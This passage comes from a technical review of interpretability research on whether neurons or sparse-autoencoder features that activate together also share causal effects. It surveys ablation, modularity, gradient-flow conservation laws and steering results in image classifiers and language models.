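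Hod and colleagues clustered neurons in image classifiers either by weights or by the squared correlation of their activity, then removed each cluster and measured the loss of accuracy. They concluded that the methods gave similar results, which seems at first to contradict the previous finding.

When a cluster spanned several layers, they removed its neurons one layer at a time. They compared each removal with the removal of 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, and summarised the results with two measures. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log(p), where p is a cluster's fractional rank among the random sets. Random clusters would score 0.98 on average, while a cluster that does more damage than all 19 random sets contributes about 3.7, so a few very important clusters can produce a high average. The effect measure describes the typical cluster. It is the average of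 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from removing the cluster and μ is the average damage from removing the random sets. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Network | Fisher, by weights | Fisher, by activity | Effect, by weights | Effect, by activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| VGG, small photos | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
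| VGG-16, ImageNet photos | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet photos | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Both methods found more highly important clusters than chance would produce, and neither was consistently better. In three of the five networks, though, the typical weight cluster did less damage than a random set, and the same was true of activity clusters.

These results are compatible with those of Lange and colleagues, because Hod and colleagues compared how well the clusters scored, not which neurons they contained. In the four-unit network, zeroing {h1, h2}, {h1, h3} or {h1, h4} lowers the total output y1 + y2 by 3 on average. A measure of total damage would therefore rate all three groups as equally important, even though no criterion puts h1 and h4 together. The two experiments also used different groupings. Hod and colleagues used ablation to test clusters but not to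 form them, so they had no effect grouping to compare with the other two.

They also looked for more specific damage by measuring how much the loss of accuracy varied between classes of image. If a cluster were a module for recognising cats, removing it should reduce accuracy on cats far more than on trucks. In every network and with every clustering method, the loss varied less between classes, on average, after removing a cluster than after removing a random set. The clusters may still perform sub-tasks that many classes share, such as detecting textures, but this experiment provides no evidence that any of them is the module for a particular class.

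In another test, they searched for an image that would excite a whole cluster at once. In the VGG networks trained on small photos, activity clusters did much better than weight clusters, with effect measures of about 1.3 to 1.4 compared with 0.9 to 1.0. But this test favours activity clusters, because an image that excites one of several correlated neurons will tend to excite the others.

Hod and colleagues also worried that their clusters might just be sets of redundant neurons. They trained VGG networks without dropout or weight decay, which should reduce redundancy, and report that clusters in these networks often scored higher. This evidence is shaky because the tables for the ablation test and the image test give almost identical figures for these networks, so at least one set is presumably a copying mistake.

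### Building the modules in

A more direct way to study how weights relate to function is to build a network with modules in its wiring and test whether they specialise. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network was fully connected internally and received one handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if the two had the same parity, and the second otherwise. A sensible way to divide the task would be for each sub-network to recognise its own digit and send the other only that digit's parity, which takes one bit.

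If a fraction p of the possible connections between the halves exists, the modularity of the wiring is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when everything is connected and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, as the connections between them disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output stage to name either digit from one half's activity, checked which half contained the 5% of weights most useful for recognising each digit, and measured how similar a half's activity stayed when only one of the digits changed.

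| Connections each way, out of 10,000 | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | None expected, since there are no structural modules |
| About 1,765 | 0.35 | Little or none is possible |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | Starts to rise substantially on the weight-based measure |
| About 100 | 0.49 | Starts to rise on the other two measures |

A network scientist would call a two-module network with Q = 0.4 very modular, yet each half could still process both digits. This is partly because Q counts connections, not the information they carry. A hundred connections between the modules can carry far more than one bit, but reducing them to one only raises Q from 0.49 to 0.50.

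Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per half and again found only weak specialisation above Q = 0.4. Specialisation was stronger when the network had few neurons or few connections between its halves, and when each half saw only its own digit. When both halves saw both digits, they specialised mainly if neither half was large enough to recognise both digits. When the two digits were usually the same, specialisation disappeared, because one digit was then usually enough to predict the other.

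Specialisation also changed over time. With many connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. When a digit appeared in only one half's input, both halves began to represent it. A single division of the units can therefore describe a recurrent network accurately at one moment and badly a few steps later.

Béna and Goodman point out that the experiments tested only the two built-in halves, so they could have missed a group of neurons that spanned both halves and had a clear function. In some networks, one half made the final decision while the other supplied context. The measures counted this division of labour as a lack of specialisation because they looked only for specialisation in particular digits.

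Training can also impose modules on a network's activity. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks to keep two sets of neurons as statistically independent as possible while storing two bits or separating two mixed signals. Clear modules appeared first in the correlations. The weights became modular later, and only moderately. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that functional specialisation may drive structural change, but the training directly rewarded independence between the two sets, so it's not surprising that the correlations changed first. Still, the result shows that a network can have clear co-activation modules while its weights are only moderately modular.

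*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a similar intervention in a convolutional digit classifier. A training penalty made units with the same preferred digit respond more alike, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. In the clustered network, attributions became more specific to each digit, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. Attribution includes activation as a factor, so sharper activity would make it more specific even if the units' effects had not changed. The stronger connections are better evidence because the penalty does not act on them directly. Training can evidently bring the groupings closer together, and two networks with the same accuracy can differ in how modular they are.

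### Neurons or directions

All these experiments assign whole neurons to modules, which can hide modules that consist of directions. Suppose two neurons have activations u1 = a + b and u2 = a − b. Function A uses u1 + u2 = 2a, and function B uses u1 − u2 = 2b. Zeroing either neuron damages both functions, so ablating neurons does not separate them. Removing the shared component a leaves activations of b and −b, so function A receives 0 and function B still receives 2b.

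Saha and colleagues searched for modules of this kind in their recurrent networks, which had 256 units. Besides sorting the units themselves, they tried rotating the axes, as in the example above, and using other linear maps, for which the directions for two tasks need not be at right angles. They limited how much these maps could stretch the space. They scored each division with a double dissociation index:

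DDI = max(0, min(T_A, T_B) − max(C_A, C_B))

T_A is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the part for A, and C_A is the fall on task A after ablating the part for B. T_B and C_B are the same quantities for task B. The index uses the smaller intended effect (T_A or T_B) and the larger side effect (C_A or C_B), so a part that damages only one task can't make up for another that damages both.

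| Network and tasks | Units | Rotated subspaces | Linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (similar to ReLU), two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, the same two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion or colour | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

For the unrelated tasks in the tanh networks, choosing the neurons by optimisation rather than by selectivity raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08.

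The last row comes from ten separate networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which of the two to report. Even rotation revealed nothing in these networks. The table below shows how accuracy changed when Saha and colleagues ablated the linear subspaces.

| Ablated part | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
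| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| All remaining directions | 72% | 72% |

Guessing between the two options gives 50% accuracy, so the accuracy after ablating the motion subspace shows that the network has lost nearly all its ability to judge motion. The index could not have gone much above 0.37 in these networks, so 0.28 is a stronger result than it appears on a scale that ends at 1. But both tasks also depend on the remaining directions, so the two subspaces are not complete circuits for motion and colour.

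In the same networks, correlation and intervention clearly disagreed about a direction. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the axis along which activity best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and another for colour. The axes accounted for 77% and 76% of the variance in the evidence, so an analyst who had only the regression would probably have called the first axis the network's representation of motion. But ablating either axis changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

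This comparison is a little unfair to the regression, because it removes only one regression direction, while the successful subspaces had around 15 or more directions. A subspace made of the 15 most predictive directions might have done better. The comparison still supports the narrower conclusion that a direction can predict a variable very well without the network depending on it.

A more serious worry is that a flexible enough map could produce a dissociation in any network. The search also started the more flexible maps from the results of stricter ones and kept the version that scored best on a rough measure of dissociation, so their higher scores are partly to be expected. Saha and colleagues ran several controls in the motion and colour networks. Learned maps scored 0.26 on average, random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers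 scored 0.01.

The method also failed, as it should, to separate two tasks that share most of their computation. Both tasks compare two stimuli, but only one has a delay between them. The best index for this pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. The maps therefore seem to find separations that exist in the network.

Saha and colleagues also report subspaces for content and style in vision models, and for syntax and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their evidence for these is of a different kind. For each image, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in a subspace had the same content or style. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, neighbours with the same style were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and neighbours with the same content were about five times as common in the content subspace as in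 the style subspace. Sorting individual units into two sets gave ratios close to 1.

Retrieval shows what information a subspace contains, which is upstream evidence. It doesn't show that the model uses the content subspace to recognise objects or the syntax subspace to continue sentences. Saha and colleagues note that the missing test is to remove the content subspace and check whether object recognition fails while texture judgements remain intact. That test is worth running because the motion axis also contained the right information but turned out to be dispensable.

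### What small networks can establish

A digit classifier is enough to refute the general claims that units with similar activity must have similar effects and that modular wiring guarantees specialised modules. Lange and colleagues also expect the mismatch between upstream and downstream similarity to be robust. That's a reasonable guess, because the mismatch was present before training and persisted across most settings. But all their networks had the same architecture and task, so we can't infer from their results how large the mismatch is in a language model.

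Numerical thresholds are even less likely to carry over to language models. Specialisation appeared near Q = 0.49 in a task where two modules needed to share one bit, which Béna and Goodman suggest may be why it required such sparse connections. A language model has many more than two parts, and they presumably need to share much more information.

Results from larger networks are mixed, partly because the experiments measured different things. When Hod and colleagues moved from digits to ImageNet, they found that clusters in VGG-16 were more important than random sets on average, but clusters in ResNet-18 were not. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports the most encouraging result for co-activation, an overlap in downstream features, but this overlap does not show how to group the features.

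Bhandari and colleagues studied much larger language models, Llama 2 and two relatives. They found that each group of weight matrices had its own mix of skills, but the groups of skills did not match psychologists' categories, such as memory and language. Fine-tuning a skill's own group of matrices changed the weights more than fine-tuning a random group, but had no clear advantage. Fine-tuning the whole model gave the highest accuracy. These results are only indirect evidence against sharply localised skills, because fine-tuning shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it currently performs it.

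None of these experiments compares the membership of upstream and downstream clusters in a language model. One could cluster the SAE features of a single layer once by activity and once by each feature's individual effects on many outputs, then compare the two clusterings with each other and with those from an untrained copy of the model. The experiment would need several SAEs, because different training runs produce different features. Until someone does this, we have good reason from the small networks to check a co-activation module by intervention, but no estimate of how often the check will fail.

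## Why the groupings can differ in a trained network

Lange and colleagues found that upstream and downstream clusters disagree, but not why. One can work out much of the answer on paper for a network without activation functions, whose two layers compute

h = Ax and y = Bh

Row i of the matrix A holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of B holds its outgoing weights. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, three of the similarity measures become simple products, leaving aside signs and normalisation:

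- Input sensitivity: AAᵗ
- Covariance: AΣAᵗ
- Output sensitivity: BᵗB

The upstream measures depend only on A and the inputs, and the downstream measures (including the Hessian, if the loss is squared error) depend only on B.

Two measures give the same clusters if one matrix is a multiple of the other. The two upstream measures meet this condition when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because Σ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Upstream and downstream clusters are guaranteed to agree only if AΣAᵗ is a multiple of BᵗB, and nothing so far connects A with B.

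### One function, many groupings

The function a network computes does not determine how its covariance relates to its output sensitivity. For any invertible matrix G, replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since BG⁻¹GAx = BAx, but the covariance becomes GAΣAᵗGᵗ and the output sensitivity becomes (G⁻¹)ᵗBᵗBG⁻¹. The three invented networks below have four linear units each, and all compute y1 = 2x1 and y2 = 2x2 from independent inputs of equal variance.

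| Units | Outputs | Co-activation grouping | Effect grouping | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = h2 = x1, h3 = h4 = x2 | y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h3 + h4 | {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | 8 |
| The same | y1 = h1 + h2 − h3 + h4, y2 = −h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 | {h1, h2}, {h3, h4} | {h1, h3}, {h2, h4} | 12 |
| h1 = x1, h2 = 0.71(x1 + x2), h3 = x2, h4 = 0.71(x2 − x1) | y1 = h1 + 0.71(h2 − h4), y2 = h3 + 0.71(h2 + h4) | None | None | 8 |

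The first two networks have identical activations and outputs but different effect groupings. In the second network, h1 and h3 push the outputs in exactly opposite directions. Output sensitivity ignores signs, so it counts the two units as similar. In the third network, every unit is equally similar to two others and unrelated to the remaining one, so no division has a higher modularity score than leaving all four units together.

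In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) described every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task in a two-layer linear network. These include more solutions than G provides, because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that don't affect the output. In one demonstration, they chose weights that made the hidden activity for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy.

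A similar demonstration used a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognised handwritten digits. An optimiser reshaped the network's activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce such a pattern. The demonstration shows only that requiring correct answers puts few limits on activity, so any agreement between the groupings must come from how training selects among the possible solutions.

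### What training adds

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill on the loss in infinitely small steps. Let M be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product BA. The chain rule gives

dA/dt = −BᵗM and dB/dt = −MAᵗ

Multiplying the first equation on the right by Aᵗ, or the second on the left by Bᵗ, gives −BᵗMAᵗ both times. If we add each result to its own transpose, the left-hand sides become the rates of change of AAᵗ and BᵗB, which must therefore be equal. It follows that the difference

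D = BᵗB − AAᵗ

stays constant throughout training, whatever the data or the loss. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used this law to analyse linear networks of any depth. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that it holds for any two neighbouring layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

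If all weights start close to zero, D starts close to zero and stays there while the weights grow, so BᵗB and AAᵗ are nearly equal at the end of training. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, upstream and downstream clusters should agree. Larger starting weights give a larger D because the random numbers in A and B are unrelated, and gradient flow preserves this mismatch.

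Weight decay does. If both layers have weight decay of strength λ, the equation for D becomes dD/dt = −2λD, so D shrinks exponentially:

D(t) = D(0)e^(−2λt)

The equation holds for any starting value of D, although Arora and colleagues needed only the case where D starts at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 37% of D's initial value would remain after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. With λ = 0.00001, the setting Lange and colleagues used whenever they varied dropout or the L1 penalty, halving D would take about 350,000 steps at the same learning rate.

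The original four-unit network, in which y1 = h1 + h3 and y2 = h2 + h4, is far from this pattern. Its D is −1 for the pairs that are active together, +1 for the pairs that feed the same output, and 0 everywhere else. If its units were linear, gradient flow could not have reached these weights from very small initial weights, with or without weight decay. It would have tended towards a network in which every unit equals (x1 + x2)/2 and each output is half the sum of the units. That network computes the same outputs with a total squared weight of 4 instead of 8, and its four units form one group by every measure.

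Even when the measures agree, the grouping is not unique. Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the least total squared weight all satisfy AAᵗ = BᵗB, and that any rotation of the hidden layer gives another such solution. The first and third networks in the table are both solutions of this kind. Their upstream and downstream measures agree perfectly, but one has two clean modules and the other has none. Whether neurons in a linear network form modules can therefore depend entirely on the random starting weights.

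In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) argue that conclusions drawn from conservation laws are questionable because real training takes finite steps on random batches of data. In their analysis, noise pushes each unit towards equal average squared gradients on its incoming and outgoing weights, while weight decay pushes it towards equal squared weights. The result lies somewhere between the two. The law for D is therefore a good guide when steps are small and there is little noise, and strong enough weight decay is a separate reason to expect balance.

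### What a ReLU changes

For ReLU networks, Du and colleagues proved only that the diagonal of D stays constant. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one unit's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. The off-diagonal entries, which compare different units and so determine the clusters, can change. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that no other independent quantity stays constant for every dataset, so no further law of this kind constrains them.

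Du and colleagues also trained a three-layer ReLU network with small finite steps. In one run, the starting weights implied total squared weights of about 10, 1 and 0.1 in the three layers. After 10,000 steps, the totals were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two totals changed only from 9 to 9.9, while their ratio fell from 10 to 1.2. This is good evidence for the law, but it concerns whole layers. Layers can balance perfectly while the units inside them have quite different upstream and downstream partners.

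In the four-unit network, for example, all the weights are 1, so the diagonal of D is zero, as the ReLU law requires when training starts from tiny weights, and so the disagreement is entirely in the off-diagonal entries.

Repeating the derivation with ReLU units shows that the entry of D for two units changes only through training inputs that activate one unit but not the other. When both are active, their terms match as in a linear network, and when both are inactive, neither contributes. The four units are active on every input, so if training continued from this point, they would follow the linear law, and weight decay would gradually remove the disagreement. A disagreement can survive weight decay only if some inputs activate one unit but not another.

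For an example of a difference that survives, let x1 and x2 be independent and positive half the time, and let both outputs equal max(0, x1) + max(0, x2). Two units compute max(0, x1) and the other two compute max(0, x2). The smallest weights that produce these outputs make every unit feed both outputs equally, so all four units have the same effect, but their activity falls into two unrelated pairs. A ReLU unit's output bends along a single line, and this function bends along two, x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, so no single unit can compute both terms. A linear network could merge the pairs, but this function requires units with different activity and the same effect.

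### Correlated inputs and noisy weights

Even if AAᵗ equals BᵗB, grouping units by covariance can give a different result from both when the inputs are correlated. In the first network of the table, if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, all four units are highly correlated. Splitting them into two pairs then gives a modularity score of −0.14, compared with 0 for a single cluster. The activity therefore suggests one module, while the effects still suggest two, {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

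The strong correlations between neighbouring pixels probably don't explain the disagreement in digit classifiers by themselves. Input sensitivity in a linear network does not depend on Σ, so if correlated pixels were the only cause, it should have agreed with the downstream measures. In the digit classifiers it agreed with covariance instead, so nonlinearity or leftover differences from the starting weights are more likely explanations.

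Training can instead match activity to effects directly. Braun and colleagues calculated how random noise in the weights affects a linear network. Noise in the outgoing weights does more harm when the hidden activity is large, and noise in the incoming weights does more harm when the outgoing weights are large. If the noise is suitably scaled, the least sensitive solutions therefore minimise the sum of the squared activations and squared outgoing weights. In these solutions HHᵗ = BᵗB, where H is the matrix of hidden activations on all the training inputs. For inputs that average zero, HHᵗ is proportional to the covariance of the hidden activations, so co-activation and effect groupings agree even if the inputs are correlated.

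A linear network can generalise as well as possible while its hidden layer carries plenty of activity that doesn't affect the outputs. Resistance to input noise doesn't rule out such activity either. A high test score is therefore no evidence that the groupings agree.

Braun and colleagues checked this in ReLU digit classifiers by adding neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons were active but did not affect the outputs, so the test error stayed the same. When the weights were disturbed by noise, the error rose faster than in the original networks, because the outgoing weights were no longer zero and the added neurons affected the outputs.

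In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) propose that training tends to align activity with effects in nonlinear networks too. Their canonical representation hypothesis is that, for a layer of activations h with outgoing weights B, the matrices E[hhᵗ], BᵗB and E[ggᵗ] become proportional to each other, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. The first matrix describes activity and the other two describe effects. Ziyin and colleagues derive this proportionality from a balance between gradient noise, which expands the activations, and weight decay, which shrinks them.

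The derivation requires training to settle completely, with the random updates dying out. Updates from small batches of data rarely die out, and the hypothesis's proposers think it very unlikely to hold perfectly in every layer. In their experiments, they often found looser, power-law relations between the matrices instead. The hypothesis is a reason to expect some alignment, especially in networks trained for a long time with weight decay, but any particular layer still needs to be checked.

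### Large signals that do little work

Covariance gives the most weight to the activity that varies most, which may not be the activity that most affects the output. In the extreme case, activity along a direction has no direct effect on the output, as with nine of the ten directions in the earlier x² example. Neuroscientists call this an output-null direction (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023, *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*).

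A less extreme mismatch appears between signals that the network does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks had a separate output for each property and computed both perfectly on new data.

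*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the networks' last hidden layer, while the hard one explained around 5%. When the experimenters kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network still output the easy property perfectly, but it performed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.

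By shifting the activity along one property's direction, however, the experimenters could flip the network's answer about that property on every test input without changing any answer about the other property. The hard property needed a smaller shift. Its direction has little variance because the network uses a small signal for that property, not because the direction has little effect.

Grouping units by correlation can give a different result from grouping them by their effects on the outputs. Let e and s be independent signals that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let three units be u = 3e + s, v = 3e and w = 3e. The network has two outputs, w/3, which equals e, and u − v, which equals s. The signal e accounts for 90% of the variance of u, so u has a correlation of about 0.95 with both v and w. The most correlated pair is v and w, which are identical. Grouping by effect instead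 puts v with u, because both affect only the second output, and leaves w on its own.

Most units in the trained networks responded to the easy property, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to vary more with the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that clustering might therefore group units that carry both signals with units that carry only the easy one.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy properties first. The variance of the easy signal kept growing long after the networks had learned the easy property, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another part comes from how the hard property is measured, because a network can compute it through several different intermediate steps, which spread its signal over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues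 counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained on the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

How common a property is also matters. Properties present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks output all of them with perfect accuracy. The preference for easy properties had exceptions. With moderate dropout and the Adam training algorithm, fully trained networks represented the hard property slightly more strongly. In one experiment with pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour more easily. So one can't correct for the bias by assuming that the strongest signal is the easiest property.

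The bias may also affect the list of units before any clustering starts. Training a sparse autoencoder minimises its squared reconstruction error, which favours signals with high variance. A low-variance signal that the model relies on might get no feature of its own, and no method of grouping the features could then recover it.

Interventions only partly solve this, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with methods that favour strong signals, such as regression or clustering. An ablation that has the expected effect confirms that the chosen feature matters, but other features might matter as much. A strong intervention can even hide those other features by overwhelming their contributions to the output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for behaviour that the known features do not explain. This works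 well in a network with two outputs, where a researcher would soon notice that no known feature explained the second, but it is much harder in a system with many kinds of behaviour.

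## Language-model features that detect a concept without producing it

Activity and effect can differ even within a single SAE feature, because a feature has one vector for its input and another for its output. If x is the layer's activation vector, the feature's own activation is

z = σ(w_enc · x + b)

where b is a constant and σ is a function, such as a ReLU, that leaves most features at zero. The feature then adds z·w_dec to the SAE's version of the layer. The encoder vector w_enc determines which texts switch the feature on, and the decoder vector w_dec determines what later layers receive from it.

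Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in published SAEs. In Gemma 2 9B, their cosine similarity averaged about 0.8 but was only about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was substantially lower at every depth. Even if the two vectors were identical, later layers could still respond to w_dec in a way that has little to do with what activated the feature.

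### Labels made from activating texts

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They don't use the output of the model being studied. If a feature fires on the word "primary", its label will mention "primary" whether the feature makes the model write about schools, redirects its attention or has no effect.

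*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also describes an intervention-based way to score features, by amplifying a feature and examining the text the model then generates. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite that paper's finding that labels based on activating texts had a weak negative correlation with the features' causal role. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) similarly reports that the most selective features were not the ones whose ablation had the largest causal effect.

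Comparisons of whole SAEs are slightly more encouraging. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a Kendall correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable an SAE's features were and how well they could steer the model. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Directions found without an SAE can also detect a concept without producing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes two directions in a 2,304-dimensional activation space that each separated fake examples from real ones almost perfectly. Their cosine similarities with the direction used for intervention were only 0.12 and −0.06, and their similarity with each other was 0.11. Many directions can detect the same thing, so finding one is weak evidence about which direction the model uses.

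### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues scored detection and production separately in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature would favour most if it acted on the output directly. Arad and colleagues found these tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's decoder vector by the weights that produce the logits.

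The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. The score is the resulting rise in

(1 − r/V) · p

where r and p are the rank and probability of the best-placed token on the list, and V is the size of the vocabulary. A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes a listed token almost certain to come next.

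One feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It fires on "primary", but amplifying it moderately doesn't steer the text towards that word. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

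Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, input scores were mostly high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly follow the detected one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and a feature for "entered" made it write "into".

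The input score counts only cases where a feature fires on the same tokens that it promotes, so a feature can score 0 and still detect something. For example, a feature that fires on "her long" and promotes "hair" would score 0, although an analyst could easily describe the texts that activate it. The low overlap therefore shows that features rarely promote the words they fire on, but features could still often have both a recognisable trigger and a recognisable effect.

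Selecting features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average count rose from 0.5–0.6 without selection to 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Using all the features from later layers gave about 0.8, so the output score is more informative than depth alone. But this test counts the same tokens that determine the output score, so some of the agreement is built in.

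The AxBench benchmark is a more independent test. A language model rates steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. The table gives the combined scores, from 0 to 2, for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
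| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selecting features by output score helps, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report. Their figure is correct relative to AxBench's original result. Relative to their own repetition of the experiment, selection improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The selected features also cover only some of the benchmark's concepts, while the figures for prompting cover all of them.

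### The same direction in different contexts

The output score comes from a single neutral prompt, and a direction that has no effect there may have a large one elsewhere. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that for small interventions

change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

The concept's probability, P, is the total probability of the tokens that express it. Capacity is the standard deviation, across tokens, of the logit changes caused by moving the activations along the direction. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)). Alignment is the correlation between a token's logit change and whether it expresses the concept. These last three quantities weight each token by its current probability.

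Suppose a direction raises the logit of every concept token by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. According to the formula, the concept's probability rises by 25 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only 0.1 points if it starts at 0.1%.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. Each concept's direction ran from the average activation on neutral text to the average on text about the concept. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the direction could suppress its own concept. They also calculated the best direction for promoting each concept in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were nearly at right angles.

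Linear probes are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. Ordinary probes had a median accuracy of 93.8%. Restricting them to the 128 directions with the highest capacity reduced accuracy to 90.4%, but steering with the restricted probes worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. The ordinary probes had apparently relied partly on directions that predict a concept but barely affect the output.

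### The shape of a feature's effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect of removing one feature varies between contexts. They replaced a layer's activations with the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and recorded the logits. Then they repeated the run with one feature set to zero and subtracted the first logits from the second. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so the difference came from removing the feature and not from the SAE's errors.

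Each context gives one vector of logit changes, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Hoang and colleagues took these vectors from up to 64 contexts in which the feature is active, scaled them to length 1, and classified the shape of the cloud they formed. The main requirement for a single shared direction was an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between contexts. If a cloud failed this test, they checked whether it ran both ways along one axis, formed several tight clusters, or lay mostly within a few dimensions. They called some of the remaining clouds diffuse and left others without a defined shape.

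They expected the shape to depend on what the feature does. A value-like feature carries stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. The names come from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer gives the location of data.

Value-like features came from a search for sets of features that, when swapped between prompts, would change a city's country but not its language or continent. Pointer-like features had to be active on at least 90% of correctly answered prompts in one of four tasks: copying from a sequence, looking up labels, applying made-up rules and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because it also requires knowing vocabulary.

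The pointer-like features do affect the model's accuracy. In one SAE, removing the nine features selected for the label task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 94% on average. But in a different SAE, removing the five copying features reduced accuracy only to 96%.

The table combines results from three types of SAE, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some pointer-like features appear more than once because they were selected for several tasks.

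| Shape of the effects | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Both ways along an axis, or several clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Other low-dimensional structure | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No defined shape | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |

Almost no features of either kind have one consistent effect on the logits. Low-dimensional effects are much more common among value-like features, occurring in 14% to 36% of them depending on the type of SAE. These figures exclude 8,750 value-like features that had too few measurable effects to classify.

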